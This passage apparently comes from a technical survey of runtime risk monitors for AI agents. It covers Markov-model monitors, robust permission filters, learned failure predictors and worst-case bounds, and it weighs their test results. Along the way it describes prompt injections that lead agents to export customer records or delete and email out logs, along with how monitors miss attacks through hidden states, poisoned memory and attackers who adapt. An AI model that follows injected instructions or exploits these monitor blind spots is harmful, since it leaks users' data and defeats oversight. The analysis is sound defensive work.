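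Of CENTRY's 28 theorems, the one most relevant to deployment guarantees that all three risks stay within their limits for a given number of steps. It relies on the fact that the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. Suppose an operator accepts a 3% chance of any breach over 1,000 steps, about a day's email for the example agent if each email is one step. Three risks over 1,000 steps give 3,000 chances to fail, so the probability of failure at each can be at most 0.001%. The theorem also assumes that the monitor's estimates are accurate to within that margin, which would be extremely hard to verify.

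Banerjee and Raju have not tested CENTRY experimentally, but they describe a useful test. A tester would change one component, for example by swapping in a weaker model, and keep the others as constant as possible. If the monitor works, the model's rating should rise while the dataset and hardware ratings stay roughly the same.

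## How does an online Markov model estimate failure while an agent runs?

A Markov model assigns a chance of failure to each state an agent can be in, so the estimate changes as the agent moves between states. *AgentGuard*, the monitor that Koohestani proposed in September 2025, learns such a model from the agent's behaviour and updates it while the agent works. The operator must decide what counts as a state but doesn't have to supply the probabilities, whereas Banerjee and Raju supplied them for their medical assistant.

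### From a log to a Markov decision process

AgentGuard converts the raw inputs and outputs it observes into events, each of which moves the agent from one state to another. A developer writes the rules for this conversion by hand. For example, when the coding agent from the first section tests its changes on a live system, a test might print 300 lines of output, but the model uses only whether the tests passed, the tests failed or the agent deleted live data.

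The monitor then counts. Let *C*(*s*, *a*) be the number of times the agent took action *a* in state *s*, and *C*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) the number of those times that the next state was *s*′. The estimated transition probability is

*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) / *C*(*s*, *a*).

If the coding agent has run 200 live tests, of which 140 passed, 50 failed and 10 deleted data, the estimated probabilities of these outcomes are 70%, 25% and 5%. If the next test deletes data, the estimated probability of deletion rises to 11/201, or about 5.5%.

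Finally, AgentGuard sends the model to Storm, an open-source probabilistic model checker, which computes a figure such as the chance of ever reaching a failure state. The result can change after every step because the agent has moved to a new state and the counts have grown.

Koohestani demonstrates the method on RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs, with an illustrative 75%/25% split between outcomes. The demonstration shows how the parts connect, but Koohestani didn't measure whether the agent failed as often as the model predicted or how much the monitoring slowed it down. Koohestani lists the hand-written states and the overhead of repeating the model check as limitations.

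### Computing the chance of failure

Let *x*(*s*) be the probability that an agent now in state *s* ever fails. In a Markov chain, *x*(*s*) is 1 if *s* is a failure state and 0 if the agent can't reach failure from *s*. For every other state,

*x*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*) × *x*(*s*′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The chance of failing from here is the average of the chances of failing from wherever the next step leads. The rule for zero is necessary because an agent that has finished safely stays in its final state forever, which gives the equation *x* = *x*, and any number satisfies that.

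Model checkers most often solve these equations by value iteration (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021, *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*). The program starts with 1 for failure states and 0 for all others, then applies the equations repeatedly. For the coding agent, the estimate goes from 5% to 6.25% to 6.56% and settles at 6.67%. The estimate after *k* rounds is also the chance of failing within *k* steps, which is useful for an agent whose runs have a step limit.

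Because an MDP leaves the agent's choice of action open, it has a range of failure probabilities instead of one. The maximum assumes the most dangerous available action in every state:

*x*max(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *x*max(*s*′).

The formula for the minimum has "min" in place of "max". For the coding agent, which can also test on a copy, the minimum is zero and the maximum is 6.7%, as in the first section. An operator who requires the risk to stay below a limit should use the maximum, which *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) defines as the worst case for such a requirement. The minimum shows only whether the agent could still avoid failure. To predict what this agent will do, the monitor also has to estimate how often the agent picks each action, which turns the MDP back into a Markov chain.

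### Learning the states from traces

Choosing which facts a Markov model should track is harder for an agent than for a board game, where the modeller can consult the rules. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck et al., 2026) models a children's game in which players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The model tracks the fruit left on the trees, the raven's position and the dice, but leaves out the basket because its contents don't affect who wins. The full game still has about 22,500 states. An agent has no rulebook, and its memory, tool outputs and instructions can vary in far more ways than the game can.

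*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu et al., 2026) replaces the hand-written states with states learned from traces, which are logs of an agent's steps in order. At each tool call, it records a snapshot of selected variables, such as whether the tests have passed or how many files the agent has written. It then builds a decision tree of yes-or-no questions about these variables. Each snapshot ends at one leaf, and each leaf becomes a state of the MDP.

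The software picks the question whose answer best predicts which tool the agent will call next. It measures this by information gain, the drop in entropy. Suppose half of the snapshots come before a file read and half before a write, so the entropy is 1 bit. The question "has the agent written a file yet?" divides them into two equal groups. A read follows 90% of the snapshots in one group, and a write follows 90% in the other. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits, an information gain of 0.53 bits. The software stops dividing a group when no question has an information gain above a set minimum.

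The next tool call is convenient to predict because every log records it, but the facts that predict it aren't always the ones that matter for safety. A question whose answer is "yes" for one snapshot in 10,000 can't provide more than about 0.0015 bits of information about the next call, however dangerous those snapshots are. Injections are so rare for the example agent that the tree would probably never split on whether an email contains one.

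TriCEGAR is named after counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an older technique that *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) applied to MDPs. A program starts with a few coarse states and looks for a path to failure. If the real system couldn't follow that path, the program divides the states that made it look possible and searches again. Koohestani and colleagues would check the path against the logged traces instead of the real system. If one run went from A to B and another from B to C, the model contains a path from A to C that no run has followed, which would be a reason to divide B. But a path missing from the log could also be an attack that hasn't happened yet. The researchers acknowledge that the method guarantees nothing about unobserved behaviour, and they have not yet implemented the refinement.

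Their prototype reports the maximum chance of success and the minimum chance of failure, and can warn the operator when that minimum passes a threshold. They call these figures conservative, but both assume the agent makes the best choices available. The coding agent's minimum chance of failure stays at zero as long as it could use the copy, so the prototype would never warn the operator, even if the agent ran every test on the live system.

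The prototype also flags a run as unusual if the product of all its transition probabilities is much lower than normal for a run of that length. Each is the probability of a tool call's result, given that the agent made the call, so an unusual choice of tool doesn't lower the product if the result is predictable. For example, if sending an email almost always succeeds, the product isn't unusually low when an agent emails customer records to a stranger, unless the states distinguish that email from others.

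The researchers tested this part on 1,000 ordinary traces from randomised file operations and 1,000 traces with deliberate anomalies, such as extreme lengths or an odd balance of reads and writes. The software detected anomalies in both length and balance, but raised many false alarms about balance, which the researchers attribute to states that cover too many different situations. They didn't test whether its failure probabilities were right.

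Researchers are developing other ways to define the states automatically. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to guide the abstraction. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) rebuilt *ProbGuard* without its hand-written rules, using each activity in the log as a state, and found that the states were visited too rarely for reliable estimates.

### The example agent as a chain

The customer-support agent complies with 2% of injections. A Markov chain splits this into two steps, since the agent must query the records before it can export them. Suppose an email contains an injection with probability 0.0001, an injection leads to a query of the records with probability 0.2, and that query leads to an export with probability 0.1.

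| What the monitor knows | Chance of an export | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| An email is about to arrive | 0.0001 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.000002 | $0.80 |
| The email contains an injection | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | $8,000 |
| The injection has led to a query | 0.1 | $40,000 |

The first row agrees with the annual figures, because 365,000 emails at 0.000002 each give 0.73 exports a year. A live model adds the information in the other rows.

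### When the injection is hidden

The table assumes that the monitor can recognise an injection, but if it could do so reliably, the company would delete the email. In practice, the monitor sees only that the agent has queried the database, which a support agent does all day. If the agent looks up an account for half of its emails, it makes about 500 ordinary queries a day and one injected query every 50 days. Only one query in 25,000 is therefore injected, and the chance of an export after a query is about 0.0004%, not the 10% that a monitor would report if it treated every query as the third row of the table.

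A detector for injections helps less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose it catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean emails. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged email contains an injection is

(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.9%.

About 0.9% of alarms are real injections, and the chance of an export after an alarm is 2% of that, or about 0.018%. This is 89 times the risk from an average email. The company would get about ten alarms a day, and roughly one every 11 days would be a real injection.

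Catching every injection would raise the risk after an alarm to only 0.020%. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of clean emails would raise it more, to 0.17%, because clean emails outnumber injections 10,000 to 1. If the agent makes a query after an alarm, the risk doubles to about 0.036%, provided that the detector flags ordinary emails equally often whether or not the agent makes a query.

A better choice of state could help more than a better detector. Handling an ordinary email requires only the account of the customer who wrote it, whereas an export requires other customers' records. If the log shows whose records the agent queried, and ordinary work never involves another customer's, the monitor can recognise the dangerous state and report the 10% without detecting the injection.

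### How the assumptions fail

All these figures depend on the Markov assumption that the future depends only on the present state, which an agent with a memory can easily violate. An email on Monday might plant an instruction that the agent follows on Thursday, after the chain has returned to its starting state. Suppose one run in 100 begins with a poisoned memory and has a 10% chance of an export, while the other runs have no chance of one. A model that doesn't record the poisoning gives every run the average risk of 0.1%, which is a hundredth of the true risk for a poisoned run and too high for the others.

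In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) test the Markov assumption by checking whether the previous state helps to predict the next one once the current state is known. They used a simulated file system in which an agent needs confirmation before it changes anything in a protected directory. With the full set of states, the test found no dependence on the previous state in any of the 15 combinations of state and action with enough data. When they removed the record of confirmation from the states, the test found dependence in four of seven combinations, which showed that the reduced set was inadequate. Passing the test doesn't prove that a set of states is adequate, because an older event or an unvisited state could still matter.

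Rare transitions cause a different error. Koohestani and colleagues assign zero probability to any transition the agent has never made. The example agent has a 48% chance of getting through its first year without an export, and the count-based estimate of its export risk would then be zero. *ProbGuard* avoids zeros by adding one to each count, which for two outcomes is the same as using the Bayesian model's uniform prior. After seven injected queries and no export, this gives an estimate of 1/9, or 11%, but most of that figure comes from the added counts, and it takes many more observations to outweigh them.

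The counts also describe the past, so the estimate is slow to reflect changes. Suppose an agent has failed in 1% of 10,000 logged steps, and a new language model then raises the rate to 10%. After another 1,000 steps, the combined estimate is only 1.8%. The operator could delete the old counts at each update, but would lose the data on tools that haven't changed. In the example agent's chain, the 0.2 and the 0.1 depend on the language model and on how persuasive the injections are. The 0.0001 depends on how many attackers there are, and could rise quickly after one of them succeeds.

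### Intervals instead of single probabilities

A robust Markov model replaces each transition probability with a set of possible values, often an interval, and computes the worst case over that set. *DARSY* (2026) defines such a model with an adversary who picks from the set and may pick differently each time the system returns to the same state. Suppose the evidence about the example agent puts the chance of a query between 0.1 and 0.3, and the chance of an export after a query between 0.05 and 0.2. The export risk of a known injection then lies between 0.5% and 6%, rather than at exactly 2%.

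Baheri and Wei use this idea to build a filter that blocks dangerous tool calls. For each state and action, they take the observed frequencies and a margin that shrinks as the number of observations grows. The calculation moves as much probability as the margin allows from the safest outcomes to the riskiest. It also assumes that the agent will choose the worst action the filter permits:

*x*ₖ(*s*) = max over permitted *a* and possible *q* of Σ *q*(*s*′) × *x*ₖ₋₁(*s*′).

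Here *q* is any set of next-state probabilities within the margin, and *x*ₖ is the largest possible chance of harm within *k* steps. If the agent has never tried an action in a given state, the calculation allows any outcome on a list that the engineers supply. The software then removes permissions until the worst-case chance of harm from the starting state falls below a chosen limit.

In the simulated file system, the filters were built from 4,000 logged runs of a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A model that treated the observed frequencies as exact gave a certified risk of zero and blocked nothing, and an adversarial program then caused harm every time. The robust filter reduced the rate of harm to zero by blocking 4.2% of the combinations of state and action, and the scripted agent still completed 99% of its tasks. A Bayesian filter was equally safe but blocked 8.3%.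 Blocking every combination with fewer than ten observations was also safe, but it blocked 80.2%.

The same filter also worked for language models whose runs were not in the logs. The largest was a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Without the filter, a hidden instruction to delete production logs and email them out succeeded in 31 of 39 attacked runs. The filter reduced this to zero, and the model completed as many tasks as before. The filter already accounts for an agent that makes the worst permitted choice at every step, so it doesn't need to detect the hidden instruction. Its guarantee also still holds if the language model changes, provided that the tools, permissions, states and definition of harm stay the same.

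The engineers didn't need logs of an attack, but they had to anticipate one when choosing which facts to track. One fact recorded whether the agent had issued a destructive call, and without it the filter couldn't have connected the deletion to the email. The engineers also had to list every possible outcome of each tool call. Baheri and Wei warn that leaving one out breaks the guarantee.

The example agent is harder to protect this way because it uses the same tools for an export as for its job. If the filter blocked every email after a query, most customers would get no reply. Allowing replies only to the sender wouldn't be enough, since the sender may be the attacker. The states would have to record whose accounts the agent has looked up, so that the filter could block a message to one customer after a query about another.

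Some operators want a warning instead of a block, which raises the problem of hidden states again. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses probability intervals in a hidden Markov model, which infers the state from imperfect observations. The paper tests this method on simulations of aircraft, robots and a board game, but not on language models. In one robot simulation, a monitor with single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half of the runs, while the interval version almost always overestimated it. The difference was greatest in states that the system rarely visits, where having few observations makes the interval wide but can put a single estimate far from the true value.

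Their intervals adapt faster when new data contradict them, but not always fast enough. Each interval has a low and a high weight, which set how many past observations it counts as, and the software uses the low weight when a new batch falls outside the interval. Suppose the interval for a failure is 1% to 5%, the low weight is 100, and 20 of the next 100 steps fail. The new interval is 10.5% to 12.5%, much higher than before but still below the 20% just observed. The researchers prove that the intervals converge on the true probabilities as data accumulate, provided those probabilities stay fixed and the model has the right states. When they hid some variables from the learner in the board game, the interval monitor underestimated the risk too.

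Baheri and Wei can widen their margins to allow for missing history, but the extra margin quickly becomes large. Let *η* be the largest total absolute difference between the next-state probabilities after two histories that lead to the same state. Over *T* steps, the certified risk can rise by up to *T* × *η* / 2. For a ten-step run with a limit of 5%, *η* would have to be 0.01 or less to keep this increase within the limit. In the file-system test, chance alone could produce apparent differences of up to about 0.20, so the logs couldn't have shown whether *η* was that small.

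## How well do runtime risk estimates predict failures in tests?

In tests, three monitors could pick out many of the runs that ended badly: ProbGuard, which learns a Markov chain, and PrefixGuard and DreamGuard, which use neural networks trained on logged runs. There is much weaker evidence that their probabilities are accurate, so that failure follows one time in ten when a monitor forecasts a 10% risk. AgentGuard and TriCEGAR, the two prototypes that learn Markov models online, did not compare their failure probabilities with what agents went on to do.

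### ProbGuard in a kitchen and on the road

ProbGuard, first posted in August 2025 as Pro2Guard, takes its states from the safety rule it enforces. One rule forbids a household robot to stay out of the kitchen too long with the stove on, so the monitor tracks whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is a state. The software counts transitions between states in logged runs, and engineers rule out the impossible ones. Unlike AgentGuard, ProbGuard doesn't update the counts after deployment. When the estimated chance of staying safe falls below a threshold, it can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

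In the household tests, GPT-4o-mini controlled a simulated robot, and the developers used 30 logged runs to learn the model for each task.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

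The strictest setting cut unsafe runs by 94%, but largely because it stopped most runs. Without the monitor, the rates of unsafe and successful runs add up to 100%, which suggests that every run ended in either harm or success. At the strictest setting, only 13% did. Stopping the other 87% at random would have left 5.3% of runs unsafe, so the forecasts account only for the further drop to 2.6%. They were somewhat informative, since about 20% of the runs that the monitor allowed to finish were unsafe, compared with 41% without the monitor.

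Warning the agent led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it at a threshold of 0.5. The developers also compared ProbGuard with AgentSpec, which enforces hand-written rules, and reported a 12% reduction in tokens (the units of text a language model processes). Their table of safety results doesn't include AgentSpec.

The driving tests used Apollo, a simulated car that runs on neural networks and hand-written code instead of a language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before the collision or traffic violation in all seven scenarios. The developers also measured false alarms using safe drives from six other scenarios.

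| Threshold | Shortest and longest warning | Safe drives flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 and 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 and 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 and 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, almost 39 seconds, came at a setting that flagged every safe drive. At the setting with no false alarms, three of the seven warnings gave less than a second's notice. The baseline, REDriver, measures how close quantities such as speed and distance are to breaking a rule. At its most sensitive setting, it warned earlier than ProbGuard did at the 0.3 setting in three scenarios, later in two and at the same time in two. A fair comparison would also have to include REDriver's false alarms at that setting.

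Each check took about 100 milliseconds in the driving tests. For the household robot, ProbGuard worked out the risk of every state in advance, which kept the delay below 50 milliseconds with up to 32 states.

### What the statistical guarantee requires

ProbGuard can provide a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. With the developers' settings, there is at least a 95% chance that the learned model's probability of staying safe is within 10 percentage points of the true probability. This requires between 530 and about 100,000 logged runs for the household tasks, depending on the task. For driving, a weaker guarantee that covers only the monitored rule requires 185 to 1,016 runs. The developers acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't apply to the published results, because the tests used only 30 runs. If half of 30 runs fail, the 95% margin of error for the failure rate is about 18 percentage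 points either way.

The numbers are so large because small errors in a Markov chain's probabilities can cause large errors in its forecast. Suppose that at each step a car has a 0.01% chance of crashing and a 0.01% chance of reaching safety, and otherwise stays in the same state. Its chance of eventually crashing is 50%. If the monitor overestimates the chance of crashing per step by a hundredth of a percentage point, at 0.02%, its forecast rises by 17 points to about 67%. The driving models behave like this, staying in the same state more than 99.9% of the time. For these models, the developers stopped adding one to each transition count and used the raw frequencies, which give any transition missing from the log a probability of zero.

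The guarantee also requires future runs to resemble the logged ones and the states to satisfy the Markov assumption. More data won't fix a badly chosen set of states. Even if all the conditions hold, a margin of 10 points is far too wide for the example agent, because its estimated 2% chance of complying with an injection could be anything from zero to 12%.

### Learning the risk directly from logs

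*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to predict whether a run will fail within a chosen number of further steps, which removes the need to write states by hand. Each logged run needs only a label for its final success or failure. If the chosen number is three, the method labels the last four points of a failed run "about to fail" and every other point in the training data "safe".

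The monitor runs without a language model. After each step, it turns the agent's action and the result into a list of word frequencies and assigns the list to one of 16 or 32 event types learned in training. A recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of earlier steps, then updates the risk estimate.

The researchers used 62,227 logged runs from four benchmarks and kept a tenth of them for testing. They measured how well the scores rank points in a run by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of failures that the monitor catches. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and random scores have an area equal to the share of points that are about to fail. These are the results for a three-step horizon, with the alarm set to flag about 10% of successful runs:

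| Benchmark | Area, random scores | Area, PrefixGuard | Failed runs caught | Successful runs flagged | Average share of run left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 0.30 | 0.84 | 51.4% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 0.09 | 0.70 | 99.7% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| SkillsBench (tasks with written skills) | 0.09 | 0.59 | 74.1% | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 0.07 | 0.56 | 96.4% | 9.5% | 22.4% |

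The last column averages over all failed runs and counts a missed failure as zero. A WebArena run lasts about nine steps, so the average warning there leaves almost no time to act. Longer horizons give earlier warnings. When the network predicts failure at any later point, the average WebArena warning comes with 40% of the run left. The network's area also rises to 0.95, but random scores would already have an area of 0.80.

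PrefixGuard's ranking was better than every baseline's in all 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon. The strongest baseline was a recurrent network that saw only the name and status of each tool call. PrefixGuard's average lead over it ranged from 12 to 22 percentage points across the benchmarks. An untrained language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had areas between 0.08 and 0.45 at the three-step horizon. But a simpler network that doesn't track the sequence of steps came within 2.4 points of PrefixGuard on every benchmark, and did better on two. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from using the full record of each step rather than from remembering earlier steps.

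Every task in the test set also appeared in the training set, and Huang and colleagues haven't tested their monitor on new tasks or agents. The monitor predicts task failure rather than harm. They checked 359 customer-service runs from a simulated shop against five rules about orders and refunds. The agent broke a rule in 21 of the 265 runs that counted as successes. Similarly, the example agent could answer a customer's question well and export the records in the same run.

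### Predicting harm before a tool call

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains its monitor on harmful actions. Before each tool call, a small language model converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed call into lists of numbers. A recurrent network then predicts the hidden state that would follow the call, which is a numerical summary of the run. From this prediction, the monitor calculates one score for immediate harm and another for harm building up over several steps, then combines them to decide whether to allow, hold or block the call.

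The researchers trained DreamGuard and set its alarm thresholds on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which individually harmless steps add up to a violation. They then applied the same thresholds to three other benchmarks. For each benchmark, the table compares DreamGuard with whichever of six other monitors had the best balance of precision and recall.

| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe runs caught | DreamGuard: safe runs flagged | Best other monitor | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged |
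|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | TRACES | 96.3% | 33.3% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | PolicyGuard | 85.1% | 32.5% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | PolicyGuard | 54.4% | 1.9% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | AgentDoG-1.5 | 76.6% | 19.6% |

DreamGuard's false alarms were eight times as common on AgentDojo as on SafetyDrift. AgentDojo is the closest of the four tests to the example agent's situation because it tests prompt injection against agents that use tools. AgentDoG-1.5 did better than DreamGuard on it. The SafetyDrift result may also rest on very few runs. Every published detection and false-alarm rate for SafetyDrift is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. The 3.7% false-alarm rate would then represent a single false alarm, and the true rate could be as high as 19%.

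On SafetyDrift, the monitor intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, an average of 3.6 steps ahead. On ASSE-Security, where a single action usually causes the harm, it did so in only 34.8% of unsafe runs. A check took 25 milliseconds on average, compared with 5 to 19 seconds for two competitors that use a language model to reason about each call.

Lin and colleagues also ran a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, using simulated tools. Of 48 unsafe cases, 9 ended safely without a monitor and 35 with DreamGuard. Of 52 harmless cases, the agent handled 49 successfully without a monitor and only slightly fewer, 47, with DreamGuard. With TS-Guard, the next best monitor, 32 of the unsafe cases ended safely, and it matched DreamGuard on the harmless ones.

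### Bounds without independence

DreamGuard combines three scores using a formula suited to independent causes of harm, but two of the scores are averages of the same numbers over time. Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate the worst case instead, so they don't have to assume independence.

As with the filter and approval step in the first section, two checks that each miss 10% of leaks will both miss 1% of leaks if they are independent, and up to 10% if they tend to miss the same ones. 10% is the limit because two checks can't fail together more often than either fails alone. The clearest case is running the same redaction tool twice, since it will probably miss the same name both times.

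When either of two events is enough to cause a leak, the worst case is the sum of their probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, an agent redacts a file that has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, using a tool that fails 10% of the time. It then merges the result with a file that has a 20% chance of being sensitive and emails everything to an outside company. The redacted file is still sensitive at most 10% of the time, so the chance of a leak is at most 10% + 20% = 30%. If the events were independent, the chance would be 9% + 20% − 1.8% = 27.2%. A policy that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would stop the email under the worst-case estimate but allow it under the independence estimate.

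Calculating the exact worst case requires a probability for every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. The researchers therefore track only single facts and pairs. The resulting estimate can be higher than the true worst case but never lower.

The method was tested on logged runs from two agent benchmarks, leaving out any too complex for the exact calculation. At three risk limits, it blocked every run whose worst case exceeded the limit, and at least 98% of its blocks were correct. On the command-line benchmark, a simulation that assumed independence missed 30% to 40% of the runs it should have blocked. The new method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

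In these results, the approximation is close to the exact worst case, but that doesn't show that it predicts leaks. The researchers generated the detectors' error rates at random and counted a block as correct if it agreed with the worst-case calculation. The simulation was bound to do badly on that test because it isn't designed to find the worst case.

A bound can also be too cautious to use. In the Bayesian network for the example agent, the filter misses 16% of injections and the agent complies with 8%. Multiplying these rates gives 1.28%, but the true combined rate is 2% and the worst-case bound is 8%. The bound is valid, but it puts the expected loss at $1.17 million a year instead of the $292,000 implied by the true rate. The gap widens on long runs. If an agent merges 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the bound on the chance of including at least one sensitive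 file reaches 100%, compared with 64% under independence.

Knowing how the facts are related can tighten the bound. Suppose two files always contain the same data, and each has a 20% chance of being sensitive. The chance that at least one is sensitive is 20%, but the worst case would be 40% if we didn't know the files matched. Assuming independence would give 36%, so that assumption can overstate a risk as well as understate it.

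### Ranking runs and stating probabilities

A monitor ranks runs well if those that fail tend to score higher than those that don't. It can do this without being calibrated, since halving every score would keep the ranking the same but make correct probabilities wrong. The ranking is enough for a team that has time to review the riskiest 5% of runs, but a team that wants to multiply the score by the $400,000 cost of an export needs the score to be a calibrated probability.

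None of these four papers compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. ProbGuard describes its forecasts as well calibrated and cites a left turn where the estimated risk of a collision rises from 47% to 57% when another vehicle has priority. The rise is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how often the car crashed in either state.

The driving results allow a rough check of the forecasts. At the 0.7 threshold, ProbGuard flagged every drive, safe or not, so the forecast risk rose above 30% at some point in all of them. If those forecasts were correct, more than 30% of the drives would end in a violation or collision. A rate that high is possible in the mix of scenarios the developers chose, but not in ordinary traffic.

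Huang and colleagues calculated a calibration error while training PrefixGuard, but used it only to break ties between versions of the network. DreamGuard's score for accumulating harm isn't designed to be a probability. Its training target is 1 when harm is one step away, 0.51 at two steps and 0.26 at three, so a network that learned these targets perfectly would output 0.51 even when harm was certain to follow in two steps.

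Both papers set their alarm thresholds so that only a chosen share of known safe runs would trigger an alarm, and call these thresholds "calibrated". This controls false alarms on similar runs, but a score of 0.3 doesn't necessarily mean a 30% risk. With a target of 10%, PrefixGuard's false-alarm rate in testing averaged between 7% and 13%, depending on the benchmark and horizon. DreamGuard's false-alarm rate rose from 3.7% to 29.4% on runs from a different source.

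### Rare failures and attackers who adapt

Failures are common in these tests. The share of runs that failed ranged from 34% to 78% across PrefixGuard's four benchmarks and was 41% in ProbGuard's household runs without a monitor. In DreamGuard's live test, 48 of the 100 cases were designed to be unsafe. None of the papers measures how often agents fail in deployment, so we don't know how much the failure rate there differs from the rates in tests. The table shows what percentage of alarms would be correct at different failure rates, assuming that a monitor would still catch the same share of failures and flag the same share of good runs.

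| Monitor and benchmark | If 50% of runs fail | If 1% fail | If 0.1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefixGuard, τ²-Bench | 89% | 7.6% | 0.8% |
| DreamGuard, ASSE-Security | 89% | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| DreamGuard, AgentDojo | 72% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

A monitor that is right 90% of the time on a benchmark could be wrong more than 90% of the time in real use. A company can tolerate many more false alarms if each one only adds a sentence to the agent's prompt than if each one stops the agent. At the same threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard's warnings preserved 80% of the tasks that the household robot completed without a monitor, while stopping the robot preserved only 18%.

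The tests also provide little evidence about determined attackers. The ProbGuard and PrefixGuard tests included none, because they covered accidents, rule violations and failed tasks. DreamGuard's benchmarks include prompt injections, but Lin and colleagues describe no attacker who adapted to the monitor. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the security policy and how often each tool fails, but can't influence when a tool fails. That assumption is hard to meet for an agent that reads email, since the attacker writes the text that the detector has to judge. Their bound allows for any correlation between detectors, but it depends on each detector's own miss rate. If an attack raises that rate from 10% to 50%, a bound calculated from 10% no longer holds.

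The defence that Du and colleagues tested let through far more attacks on the benchmark with an automated attacker than on the other three. The automated attacker may explain much of the difference, although the model under test was different too. A monitor will probably catch fewer attacks than it did in these tests once attackers can see what gets blocked and try again.

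## Where do the probabilities come from, and how much data do they need?

Every scoring method needs at least one probability from outside. A product score needs a likelihood rating, a Bayesian network needs probability tables, and a Markov model needs transition counts. An organisation can take these numbers from experts, red-team tests, incident records or its own agent's logs. For the example agent, tests are the best source for the 2% chance that it complies with an injection, and logs are best for the 36.5 injections it reads a year. Experts usually have to supply the numbers that tests, records and logs don't provide.

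### How far experts disagree

Raters can disagree widely when they use CVSS, even though it has written definitions for each rating and so ought to be applied more consistently than a bare "low, medium or high". *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) asked 196 CVSS users to rate common types of software flaw. The scope rating records whether a flaw in one component can damage others. On all five flaws for which the researchers analysed this rating, about 60% of people chose one answer and 40% the other. The agreement coefficient, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was below 0.1 for each flaw.

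They also split 58% to 42% on whether stored cross-site scripting requires any action by the victim. In this attack, an attacker leaves malicious code on a web page, and visitors' browsers run it. If such a flaw needs no special privileges and does limited damage to the confidentiality and integrity of data, the CVSS formula scores it anywhere from 5.4 (medium) to 7.2 (high), depending only on those two disputed ratings.

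Individual participants' ratings also changed over time. Nine months later, 59 participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed band. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how well people followed the official guidance. Those who consulted the documentation did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it.

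Switching to another scoring system can change the answer even more. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, applied four systems to 600 vulnerabilities in Microsoft products and found very little agreement, including on which ones to fix first. Some of the disagreement is reasonable, because two of the systems estimate the chance of exploitation and CVSS rates severity. But a team's choice of system still affects which vulnerabilities it fixes first, even if it chose the system for convenience.

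Averaging several raters' estimates cancels some of the random disagreement. It doesn't help when the raters all share a wrong impression, which is likely for attacks that none of them has seen.

### Tests in which the attacker can try again

Red-team tests replace opinions with counts, but an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts the attacker was allowed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026. On a benchmark of prompt injections hidden in outside material, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

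If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The table compares this formula with published results for four Claude models. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat and apply to the model operating a graphical interface without safeguards.

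| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Over 99.9% |
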